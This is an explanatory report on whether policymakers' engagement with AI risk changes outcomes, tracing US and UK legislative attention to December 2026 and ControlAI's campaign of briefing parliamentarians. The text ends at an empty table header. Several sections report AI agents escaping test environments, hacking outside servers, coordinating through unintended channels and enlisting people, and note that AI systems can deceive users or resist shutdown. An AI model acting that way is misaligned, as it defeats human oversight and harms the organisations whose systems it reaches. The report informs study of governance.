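# Does it matter whether policymakers engage with AI risk, and who should take part?

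## What political engagement with AI risk means and how it could change an outcome

AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) systems cause serious harm. The term covers harms that people already suffer, such as fraud, and harms that have not yet happened, the gravest of which is humans losing control of very capable systems. Political engagement with AI risk is what policymakers do about it short of making rules. They attend briefings, hold hearings, question companies, debate, issue public statements and introduce bills. Legislators did little of this before 2023 and a great deal by the end of 2026.

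That growth raises two questions. One is whether engagement changes an outcome, meaning the law, the conduct of AI developers or the amount of harm. The other is who should take part besides companies and officials. Candidates include academics, civil society groups, workers, people whom AI has harmed and ordinary citizens. Answering one question does not settle the other, because a parliament could hear from a balanced set of witnesses and change nothing, or pass a far-reaching law after hearing only from the companies it regulates. Still, the choice of witnesses can affect which problems legislators notice and what they write into a bill.

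### A present harm and a possible one

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific synthesis that governments commissioned, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI (systems that can do many kinds of task) into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use means that people use a system to cause harm. In a malfunction, the system itself fails or misbehaves. Systemic risks, such as job losses, come from wide adoption across the economy.

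Fraud is a malicious use of AI that is already happening. The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 counted AI-related scams separately for the first time, listing 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), a news story from a Californian television station. That is about $40,000 per complaint, and roughly 4% of all the losses to cyber-enabled crime in the FBI's count. Older adults lost $352 million of the AI-related total. AARP, the American association for older people, describes one scam in which the victim gets a call in the cloned voice of a relative in distress. Many victims never report fraud, so the true losses are probably higher.

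Bengio and colleagues define loss of control, one of the malfunctions, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Working from evidence published before December 2025, they judged that the systems of that time lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. That judgement is now a year old and doesn't cover later systems. More recently, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, put crime and misuse among the risks that have already done tangible harm. They write that the conditions that could trigger catastrophic risks remain poorly understood. A legislator who wants to act on fraud can consult a count of complaints, but no such count is available for loss of control.

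### The chain from attention to less harm

Suppose a legislator learns about voice-cloning scams in a briefing and wants the makers of cloning tools to check that customers have consent from the people whose voices they copy. Six things have to happen before the briefing protects anyone.

The problem first has to reach the agenda, the short list of issues a government is working on. Even then, policy may not change. The political scientists Baumgartner and Jones described "policy monopolies", stable arrangements that control both how people define an issue and who has access to the institutions that decide it. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) uses this idea to explain why some policy areas stagnate for long periods. If the responsible committee treats voice cloning as a matter of teaching pensioners to hang up on scam calls, a proposal to regulate the makers of cloning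 tools may never get a hearing.

Next, somebody has to draft a bill that sets out which companies it covers and what they must do. Then the bill has to pass. *Preferred Policies When There is a Concern for Probability of Adoption* (Zeckhauser, 1981) models the chance of passage as depending on who gains, who loses and by how much. It also examines how ten pieces of environmental legislation spread their costs and benefits, using methods such as coupling a measure with other legislation or phasing it in. These methods may improve a bill's chances but make the law take effect more slowly or cover less.

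A law needs an agency with money and staff to carry it out. *The Policy Implementation Process* (1975) treats implementation as starting once a legislature has passed the law and committed the funds. Implementation looks weak for AI. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found most better prepared in institutions and organisation than in verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses.

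Companies then have to behave differently, and the difference has to reduce harm. *Democratic Policy Implementation in an Ambiguous World* (2023) argues that problems are solved when people change their behavior, while policies only set out what should happen. A toolmaker might add a consent box that anyone can tick. Or it might add a real check, and the scammers might move to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. As Bengio and colleagues note, developers cannot recall such models after release, and users can remove their safeguards more easily.

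Multiplying the chances along the chain gives a feel for how quickly they shrink. The numbers here are illustrative, with no data behind them.

| Link | Assumed chance, if the previous step has happened | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Attention puts the problem on the agenda | 50% | 50% |
| Someone tables a workable bill | 60% | 30% |
| The bill becomes law | 20% | 6% |
| An agency enforces the law | 60% | 3.6% |
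| Developers change their conduct | 70% | 2.5% |
| Harm falls | 50% | 1.3% |

Five of the six links have at least an even chance, yet the whole chain succeeds only about 1.25% of the time. If campaigners guaranteed a place on the agenda, the chance of success would only double, to 2.5%. Raising the chance of passage from 20% to 60% would triple it, from 1.25% to 3.75%. A lot of extra attention can therefore change little if it all goes into a link that was already fairly strong.

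A briefing may be worthwhile even if its chance of success is small. If success meant cutting the $893 million in scam losses by a tenth, a 1.3% chance of it would be worth about $1.1 million a year, which is surely more than a briefing costs.

There are good reasons to distrust this kind of calculation. The political scientists Pressman and Wildavsky used it to argue that any US federal programme's success is a paradox, because each programme needs so many approvals. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, re-examined their model and concluded that their proof depended on its assumptions and that the probabilities had no empirical basis. One doubtful assumption is that the links are independent. A coalition strong enough to pass a law can probably also get it funded. Another is that everyone gives up after one failure. If sponsors introduce the bill in five successive sessions,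 with an independent 20% chance each time, the chance that it passes at least once rises to 67%, and the overall probability rises to 4.2%.

### Routes that bypass a statute

Engagement can also change what developers do without a new law, because the threat of one may be enough. A frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models) might expect a rule with 20% probability and have to spend $100 million to comply, for an expected cost of $20 million. If a voluntary safeguard costing $5 million would halve the chance of the rule, the company has good reason to install it, since its expected compliance costs would fall by $10 million. If the bill then fails, partly because the company installed the safeguard, anyone who counts only statutes will record a failure. But because the company chooses the safeguard, it may pick one that reassures legislators more than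 it protects the public.

Public questioning puts an executive on the record. A legislator can ask how many complaints a company has received about cloned voices, or what date it will start checking consent, and journalists, investors and lawyers can hold the company to the answer. This requires a legislator or an aide who knows enough to ask a precise question.

Governments can also act on AI risk by paying for safety research, a public body that tests models, or more fraud investigators. This doesn't require a new rule for developers, but a legislature usually has to approve the funds. Governments also buy AI, and they can write conditions into the contract, such as requiring the supplier to allow outside testing. A supplier may extend the same safeguard to every customer to avoid maintaining two versions of a product, but one that sells little to the state can decline the contract.

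Lastly, developers make voluntary commitments, often after officials ask for them. According to Bengio and colleagues, most initiatives to manage AI risk are still voluntary, and only a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into legal duties. A company can make a commitment much faster than a legislature can pass a law, but it can usually withdraw the commitment just as quickly.

All these routes skip several rows of the table. If questioning alone has a 10% chance of changing what developers do, and the chance that harm then falls is still 50%, questioning has a 5% chance of reducing harm, about four times the figure for the route through a statute. The gain might be smaller or shorter-lived, since no agency would enforce the change.

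### The counterfactual problem

Claiming that engagement changed an outcome means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it (the counterfactual). If a law had a 30% chance of passing without hearings and a 36% chance with them, the hearings raised its chance of passing by six percentage points, however prominent they were before the vote.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without political engagement, and focusing events make it especially hard to guess. A focusing event is a sudden event, such as an accident or an insider's warning, that draws political attention to a problem. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most of them changed the dominant issues on the agenda. Interest groups may also mobilise, some to widen the issue and others to contain it. Because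 the same event can lead to both hearings and a law, an observer may credit the hearings for a law that would have passed anyway because of public anger. Leaders may also decide to legislate first, then hold hearings to build the record.

Birkland concludes that outrage over the Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a fourteen-year logjam in Congress over legislation on oil spill cleanups. The order of events can't show whether the years of engagement before the spill achieved nothing or left Congress with arguments and drafts it could use afterward. A better test would compare legislators who received a briefing with similar legislators who did not, ideally with the briefings assigned at random. Even so, it would reveal more about what individual legislators do than about whether a law passes or harm decreases.

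### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting for a focusing event risks leaving action until a technology is hard to change, a problem the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). According to Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, he argued that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that the effects exist or are coming, and they must be able to change the technology. These two conditions seldom coincide. Early in a technology's development, Collingridge wrote, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify control, but once the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car, which legislators could have reshaped easily in 1908, when no one could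 foresee the smog.

Technologies get harder to control as they become entrenched. Other technologies come to depend on them, so changing one means changing many. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, adds that entrenchment is also political, because constituencies form around a technology and have an interest in keeping it as it is.

Collingridge thought that better forecasting would not help. He advised making decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo cheaply. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that early in a technology's development nobody can estimate how much of it is worth paying for without some of the foresight that Collingridge ruled out. Croy thinks that prediction comes in degrees, and that with most technologies people are somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that arrives too late.

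The record of environmental and safety regulation supports the milder view. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that experience refutes the extreme form of the dilemma, because industrial democracies have controlled many technological risks well. They did better when they understood how the harm came about, even if the technology was new, and worse with newly identified causes of harm and with capabilities that are diffuse, expansive and hard to define. By that test, voice-cloning fraud is an easier case than loss of control, because impersonation is an old crime and loss of control has no such precedent. General-purpose AI also fits the description of a diffuse capability fairly well.

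Bengio and colleagues describe a closely related problem, which they call the "evidence dilemma". If policymakers wait for conclusive evidence, society stays exposed to the risks. But if they act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work, because rules can become as hard to change as technologies.

### Regulatory capture and preemption

A bill can also pass every step in the chain and leave people worse off. One cause is regulatory capture, in which a regulator or legislative committee comes to serve the industry it oversees. This can happen without bribery. Developers have reasons to keep important information to themselves, so officials may depend on them for basic facts. The people who understand the technology may have worked for the companies, or hope to. A rule can matter a great deal to one company and only slightly to each member of the public, so the company will send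 more people to argue about it. The result may be a law that does little about fraud but shields the largest developers from competitors, because only they can afford the paperwork.

The US Constitution's Supremacy Clause lets federal law override state law, which is called preemption. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) distinguishes express preemption, which a federal statute or regulation states explicitly, from implied preemption, which it does not. Suppose ten states require a strict consent check for voice cloning, and Congress then passes a weaker national rule that displaces theirs. People in those ten states lose protection, while people in the other forty gain some. Whether harm falls overall depends on how many people live in each group and how much weaker the national rule is.

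## How lawmakers' attention to AI grew from 2016 to December 2026

The number of witnesses at legislative hearings on AI is one measure of lawmakers' attention to it. In the US Congress, 5 witnesses testified at AI-related hearings in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of data from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

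These figures cover testimony to Congress on every AI topic, so they are a poor guide to how much Congress thought about AI risk. Stanford HAI sorts the witnesses into twelve subjects. From 2017 to 2025 the largest were general AI governance, with 113 witnesses, and national security and defence, with 74. None of the twelve is loss of control or catastrophic harm, so a witness who warned of human extinction could fall under the same heading as one who discussed labels for chatbots. Because the figures count witnesses, a hearing with six officials counts six times as much as a hearing with one chief executive, however much public attention each drew. The figures also leave out letters to companies, private briefings, informal roundtables and bills, and they stop in 2025, before the busiest year.

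The 2025 edition of the same index counted 1,889 mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries in 2024, up 21% from 1,557 in 2023 and more than nine times the 2016 figure. This is an even looser measure, since it includes passing remarks about topics such as AI in schools, but it suggests that lawmakers' attention also grew outside the United States.

### A specialist subject, 2016 to 2022

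In November 2016 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired a subcommittee hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". The witnesses included Greg Brockman, who had co-founded OpenAI less than a year earlier. House members set up an AI caucus in 2017, and senators did the same in 2019. A caucus is a voluntary group of members with a shared interest, and it cannot summon witnesses or send a bill to the floor.

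State legislatures were busier. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, a study of early AI policymaking in the states by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, counts nearly 150 AI-related bills introduced by state legislators between 2019 and 2022. Many dealt with government's own use of software, and those that imposed rules usually covered a single use, such as scoring defendants before trial or screening job applicants. These legislators were not thinking about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

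### The surge of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, reminded Altman that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that he may have been thinking of jobs. In July the same subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, and from the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who both spoke about losing control of AI.

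That autumn Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues from both parties held nine "AI Insight Forums", closed meetings at which senators listened to executives, researchers, trade unionists and civil rights groups. One of the last had "doomsday scenarios" in its title. The forums weren't hearings, so a count of hearing witnesses leaves them out and can understate lawmakers' attention even in a peak year.

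Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration acknowledging that AI could cause catastrophic harm. The British government also launched an AI Safety Institute to test frontier models.

In the US, AI was still a fairly bipartisan issue. Representative Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, recalled former Speaker Nancy Pelosi saying in 2023 that AI was the most important issue Congress would face, according to the Washington news site NOTUS. In 2024 the House leaders of both parties appointed a task force of twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats. All 24 members backed the recommendations in its 253-page report.

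### Competition and deregulation in 2025

On 23 January 2025 President Trump rescinded earlier federal directives on AI and ordered agencies to remove barriers to American dominance in the technology. In February the US and Britain declined to sign a declaration on inclusive AI that 60 countries had endorsed at a summit in Paris. In December Trump issued an order against state AI laws. Britain also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the US renamed its counterpart the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

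Lawmakers remained interested in AI through all this, as the 102 witnesses of 2025 show, but they focused more on winning an AI race. Representative Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, told NOTUS in 2026 that AI was a matter of economic competitiveness, national security and China. A legislator can hold that view and still worry about AI risk, but the two conflict when someone proposes slowing development.

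### Superintelligence enters the debate

Lawmakers also began to talk more openly about superintelligence during this period, though only a few did at first. In June 2025, members of the House select committee on competition with China asked witnesses about losing control of it. That month a British minister told the House of Lords that the government would still introduce AI legislation, and named artificial superintelligence among the things to prepare for, according to a transcript on Westminster Brief, a site that covers Parliament. Not everyone considered the subject urgent. When it came up in the Lords in February 2026, one peer answered that most experts expected even human-level AI between 2040 and 2045, if at all, and asked about government contracts for small firms.

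*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes an April 2026 House Oversight subcommittee roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power" that turned to AI's dangers. Members asked about federal workers who paste sensitive data into chatbots, fake pornographic images and AI's energy use. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, compared one company's automated factories to Star Trek. Then Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel thought "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, did not think AI would kill people but wanted the government to fund safety research seriously.

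In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and hacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic also reported that agents had escaped its tests and reached other organisations' systems. On 10 August, 19 House members led by two Democrats, Greg Casar of Texas and Delia Ramirez of Illinois, asked Speaker Mike Johnson for immediate hearings with OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The Next Web, a technology news site, counted federal and state officials' responses to the incidents. It found three letters from House members, two from senators, a request for a committee briefing, a demand from Republican state officials that evidence be kept, and a bill on shutting AI down. It found no hearing, subpoena or rule, so a count of witnesses at hearings would have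 been zero for that month.

### September 2026

British politicians reacted to the same incidents. On 4 September the chair of the Commons science committee asked the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, for an update on the escaped OpenAI agents, in a letter published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). The chair also congratulated Narayan on a new post that came with a seat at cabinet meetings. In May, as a junior science minister, Narayan was asked in the Commons whether voluntary commitments were enough if advanced AI posed risks as great as those of nuclear weapons.

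Three days later, Narayan answered Parliament in a written statement, which involves no debate or vote. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told MPs about incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's own AI Security Institute. Operators had given agents a task and left them to work on it for hours or days. One agent used a previously unknown software flaw to escape its test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through channels nobody had meant to give them. Some tried to get real people to do things for them.

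Narayan added that all of the incidents happened during testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately lowered, and that ordinary security controls and monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them. But Narayan warned that if capabilities advanced faster than the means of control, they could pose a significant risk to public safety and national security. The next day, the Labour MP Alex Sobel was due to present a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. The campaign group ControlAI had been lobbying parliamentarians for such a ban. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not back it.

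On that same Tuesday, 8 September, Jacob Coxon warned on X that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon had just left Anthropic after four months as a researcher, giving up equity in the company to speak out. Current Anthropic employees agreed in public, which made the post hard to dismiss as one person's grievance. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes two of them. Evan Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Samuel Marks thought human extinction could come within the next few years.

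Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, with a handful of Republicans. They agreed on little beyond the urgency:

- Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bill written with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, to require a "kill switch" with which humans could slow or stop an AI system.
- Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.
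- Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress.
- Moran asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking" and wrote that AI needed to flourish.

Some members were unmoved. One senior Democrat anonymously told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

The House had one more week of work before a break that would last until 9 November, after the midterm elections. Solender (2026), in *Scoop*, obtained a draft letter in which Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, urged Johnson to bring members back at once and keep them in Washington until Congress advanced "meaningful, bipartisan AI safeguards". The letter had four names on 11 September. By 16 September it had 107, all of them House Democrats, as Stan (2026) reported in *Action, not vacation*. That is about half of the party's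 members in the House and a quarter of the chamber. The signatories insisted that Congress had to act but did not ask for any particular law. They granted that "reasonable minds may disagree" about how to regulate AI, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026).

The August letter about the escaped agents drew 19 signatures, and the September letter drew more than five times as many. The comparison is rough, because the letters asked for different things and an election was closer by September. Still, an insider's warning seems to have done more to mobilise members than the incidents did, which fits Birkland's account of focusing events.

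Speaker Johnson did not cancel the recess. On 15 September he told reporters that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated, that companies could regulate themselves, and that a moratorium would cost America its lead over China. Trump had called the issue a "hoax" and written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In the Senate, the Republican leader John Thune was working on an AI bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, but wasn't sure it would gain support. Thune's deputy, John Barrasso, saw no proposal ready for a vote. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported these remarks, and also that several senators said their party had not discussed AI regulation in depth at its policy lunch that day.

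On 13 September, Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called on lawmakers to "act urgently" on AI in an interview (ABC News, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026). On 17 September, he and two other Democratic leaders pressed Republicans to stay and legislate, but they did not control the schedule, and the House left Washington. Johnson and Trump had meanwhile invited AI executives to the White House, where Trump signed a voluntary accord with leading companies at the end of the month.

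### The midterms and the plans for January 2027

On 3 November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress after a campaign in which AI had played a part. Mesa (2026), in *Democrats' AI Dilemma*, describes a party that "leaned on AI skepticism". Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, had campaigned for an independent agency to regulate AI, and Sanders called AI a major issue all over the country. None of this shows that AI decided the result, and some of the anger was about data centres' effect on electricity bills, a different complaint from Coxon's.

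Voters wanted politicians to take more interest. A Reuters poll published in October found that most thought the administration and Congress were not taking the risks of AI seriously enough. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans favoured safety guardrails for AI. Respondents could agree without giving anything up, so the result is weak evidence of how many would accept slower progress or higher prices in exchange for guardrails.

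On 19 November three House members launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, the first in Congress to focus on the safety of advanced AI. Its co-chairs are Moran and two Democrats, George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, and 7 of its 26 members are Republicans. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation* that members want to propose and refine bills and, after a serious incident, to quickly gather developers, independent experts and officials to brief Congress. Whitesides said most other groups in the House either educate members or write legislation within one party.

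A select committee would be a bigger step, because the chamber creates it by a vote and can give it staff and the power to compel testimony. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan one in September, and Lieu had privately suggested the same to House Democratic leaders. Most of Solender's sources thought the idea had wide support and a decent chance. Some members disliked it because the new panel might intrude on the jurisdiction of existing committees. The anonymous Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong liked it because a select committee could learn about AI so that other members' staff wouldn't have to. That would save effort, but it could also leave most of Congress knowing no more than before. Jeffries, whom House Democrats have since nominated for Speaker by 251 votes to 11, was undecided in September. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, prefers a joint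 committee of both chambers.

The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, describes the party's plans. Schumer, who expects to lead the Senate again, listed protection from data centres' energy costs as a priority. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, will push for independent experts to test leading models and for clearer liability when AI systems cause harm. Casar wants AI executives to testify under oath. In October, Zoe Lofgren of California and other senior Democrats on House committees asked five companies to describe their security and report cases in which AI tools acted in ways their designers did not intend. From January, as chairs, they could back such requests with subpoenas.

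It is hard to tell how much of this will be attention to AI risk. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) contains a running list of the inquiries that lawmakers have promised. The entries for 22 and 23 November are all about the chipmaker Nvidia. They cover Jensen Huang's return as chief executive, the president's part in it, and whether the company obeyed export controls. These are serious matters, but a committee that spends the spring investigating them will have less time for other AI risks, such as escaped AI agents.

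In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, made up of eleven Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November. The report identifies ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety. For example, the government cannot require access to a model before its release, and developers have no general duty to report incidents. The committee calls the report the first of a series and has asked for evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which it hopes Britain will pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027.

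### Whether AI is becoming a partisan issue

The best evidence on the early years comes from a survey by Jacobson and colleagues, who emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states. The two parties were about equally worried, with 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans calling AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. Overall, 65% of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant gap between the parties. But while 67% of Democrats favored formal government regulation, only 38% of Republicans did, and most Republicans preferred lighter oversight. Support for building up the government's own AI expertise was also about 31 percentage points lower among Republicans.

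The survey's response rate was only about 2%, and the legislators who answered were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. The sample had roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so it could easily have missed a ten-point gap between the parties. The answers also date from before ChatGPT and concern biased hiring software, so they may differ from legislators' views on the risk of human extinction.

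Jacobson and colleagues then traced how four sets of AI rules became law.

| State and year | Subject | What the debate centred on | How the parties voted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Software that scores defendants before trial | Whether the public could inspect the tools | Unanimously in favour |
| Illinois, 2019 and 2021 | AI in hiring | Notice and consent in 2019, reports on applicants' race in 2021 | Together in 2019, with some Republicans opposed in 2021 |
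| Colorado, 2021 | Insurance pricing | Racial discrimination | Along party lines |
| Colorado, 2022 | Facial recognition | Several harms, with discrimination only one of them | In favour, with some Republican support |

Idaho shows most clearly how this happens. The bill's Republican sponsor, Greg Chaney, first wanted proof that the scoring tools were free of bias. Opponents denied there was any racial bias to correct, and defence lawyers argued that the existing bail system was the real injustice. Chaney then dropped the requirement but kept the part about openness, and both parties voted for the bill. Jacobson and colleagues conclude that AI bills attract both parties while the problem seems new and the remedy is mild, but that members vote along party lines once a bill touches an old dispute, such as race, or asks for tougher rules. The second Colorado law doesn't fully fit this pattern,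 because some Republicans voted for it even though it restricted what police and schools could buy. The study also covers only bills that passed, so it leaves out any that failed because the parties disagreed.

Members of Congress had taken firmer positions on AI by June 2026, when NOTUS sorted 256 of them by their public statements and bills. It classed nearly 70% of Republicans as generally positive about AI and nearly 60% of Democrats as generally critical. Fewer than 15% of Republicans were classed as critical, and fewer than 15% of Democrats as positive. One journalist made these judgements, and some changed when NOTUS asked members to check their labels. So many Democratic offices objected to "critical" that NOTUS moved a dozen members to "mixed". The labels also measure enthusiasm for AI in general, so a senator who wants faster permits for power lines counts as positive, whatever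 that senator thinks about the risk of losing control of AI.

After the joint task force of 2024, House Democrats set up their own AI commission, and Rep. Zoe Lofgren complained in a statement from her office that Republicans had been "largely MIA" on the subject. But neither party is united on AI. When Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, drafted a bipartisan bill on frontier AI, the commission's three Democratic co-chairs refused to support it. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that House Republicans had passed. The 260 state lawmakers who had written to Congress to oppose the ban included 130 Republicans and 129 Democrats, according to Public Citizen's *Congress Should Heed State Lawmakers' Request to Oppose AI Preemption*.

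By Jacobson and colleagues' reasoning, the parties should be able to cooperate on the danger that Coxon described, because it is new and not associated with either of them. There were signs of cooperation in September 2026, when Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, appeared at the same Washington event on keeping AI "pro-human". Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator from North Carolina, rejected the president's talk of a hoax. But he wanted industry to write the first rules, while Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted strong federal standards and independent testing. State legislators had split in much the same way five years earlier.

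## The case that informed lawmakers change outcomes

Some campaigners think lawmakers have done little about AI risk mainly because nobody has explained it to them. ControlAI, which lobbied for a British ban on superintelligence, bases its strategy on that belief. Its staff brief politicians one at a time and ask each to take a public position.

*What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, is ControlAI's own account of those meetings. British politicians have to know about everything from local bus services to the latest bill, often with only two to five staff, so they have little time to look for technical papers. They were very surprised to learn that AI systems can deceive their users or resist being shut down without an engineer programming them to. García Martínez also quotes an American campaigner who met at least five congressional offices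 in December 2024 that did not know existing whistleblower laws left out AI developers. In another office, a director wanted help explaining what a data centre is. A good conversation might change what these people do, because they had not already weighed the risk and dismissed it.

### Why a public stance might spread

A politician who understands the risk may still keep quiet, because talking about human extinction can look foolish. A colleague's signature on a public statement makes it safer to speak. ControlAI wants the problem to become "common knowledge", which strictly means that lawmakers know about it, know that their colleagues know, and so on.

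An invented example shows how much approaching a few lawmakers could matter. Suppose 100 members of a parliament are privately worried about superintelligence. Five will sign a statement if asked, whatever anyone else does. Ten more will sign once there are five names, 25 more once there are 15, and the other 60 once there are 40, so all 100 end up signing. But if nobody approaches the first five, nobody signs, even though every member is just as worried. The process is also fragile, because if the group of ten needed six names instead of five, the total would stay at five.

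Campaigners also want a coalition in place before a focusing event, because the event may hold politicians' attention for only a few weeks. That leaves little time to draft a bill, find sponsors from several parties and answer the obvious objections. A group that has already done this can introduce its bill within days. Early briefings are therefore supposed to raise the chance that a bill passes, as well as put the problem on the agenda.

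### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

ControlAI began with no contacts in Parliament. Its staff write to a politician, hold a briefing and ask for a signature on a campaign statement. They then encourage signatories to speak publicly and to act in Parliament, for instance by securing a debate or tabling an amendment. One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask what to do, saying, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." García Martínez now raises possible next steps earlier in the conversation.

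The statement makes three points:

- Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.
- Specialised AI systems benefit growth, innovation and public services, but superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security".
- Britain can get the benefits and limit the risks by keeping its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

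The statement does not ask for a ban. It reports other people's warnings about extinction, so signatories don't have to predict anything themselves. Even so, staffers and MPs who saw it early on said nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction".

An evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author reports that 125 parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. Of the signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They came from several parties, and the statement lists Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, among them. About three full-time staff did the parliamentary work.

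About 48.5% of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. That is a high rate, but people who agree to meet a campaign group are probably more open to its message than those who ignore the email. Meetings also can't account for all the signatures. Even if all 160 meetings had been with new prospects, a 48.5% rate would yield about 78 signatures, leaving 47 that came some other way. Some politicians signed by email or before their meeting began. Emails from constituents led to between five and ten signatures, according to the evaluation.

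García Martínez says the first supporters were the hardest to win, and that growth sped up after 40 or 50, when signatories began introducing colleagues. This fits the example of the 100 members. But the published totals suggest that signing later slowed. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (December 2025), the Labour MP Alex Sobel already counted more than 100 supporters. So fewer than 25 more signed in the next five months, or under five a month, compared with about eight a month over the previous year. ControlAI may have already signed up the most receptive politicians, or its staff may have spent more time getting supporters to act.

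Some supporters raised the issue in Parliament. On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax, a Conservative signatory, opened a Lords debate on the risks of AI. One speaker warned that there might be only about five years to protect humanity from superintelligence, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament. Three weeks later Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, asked whether the government would propose an international moratorium on superintelligence, and thanked ControlAI for its support (Hansard, 2026).

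In March MPs proposed NC12, an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Sobel drafted it with ControlAI's input, and 11 Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs co-sponsored it. The emergency would have to be reasonably likely to cause large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security or severe large-scale harm to human life. The minister would also have to report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. The Commons had not considered NC12 by the time of the evaluation in May, so it showed that MPs were engaged but had not yet changed the law.

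### The comparison with eight other campaigns

To judge whether 125 signatures was a lot, lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI's campaign with eight other British campaigns. The monthly averages below are their totals divided by the length of each campaign.

| Campaign | What supporters did | Supporters | Time | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
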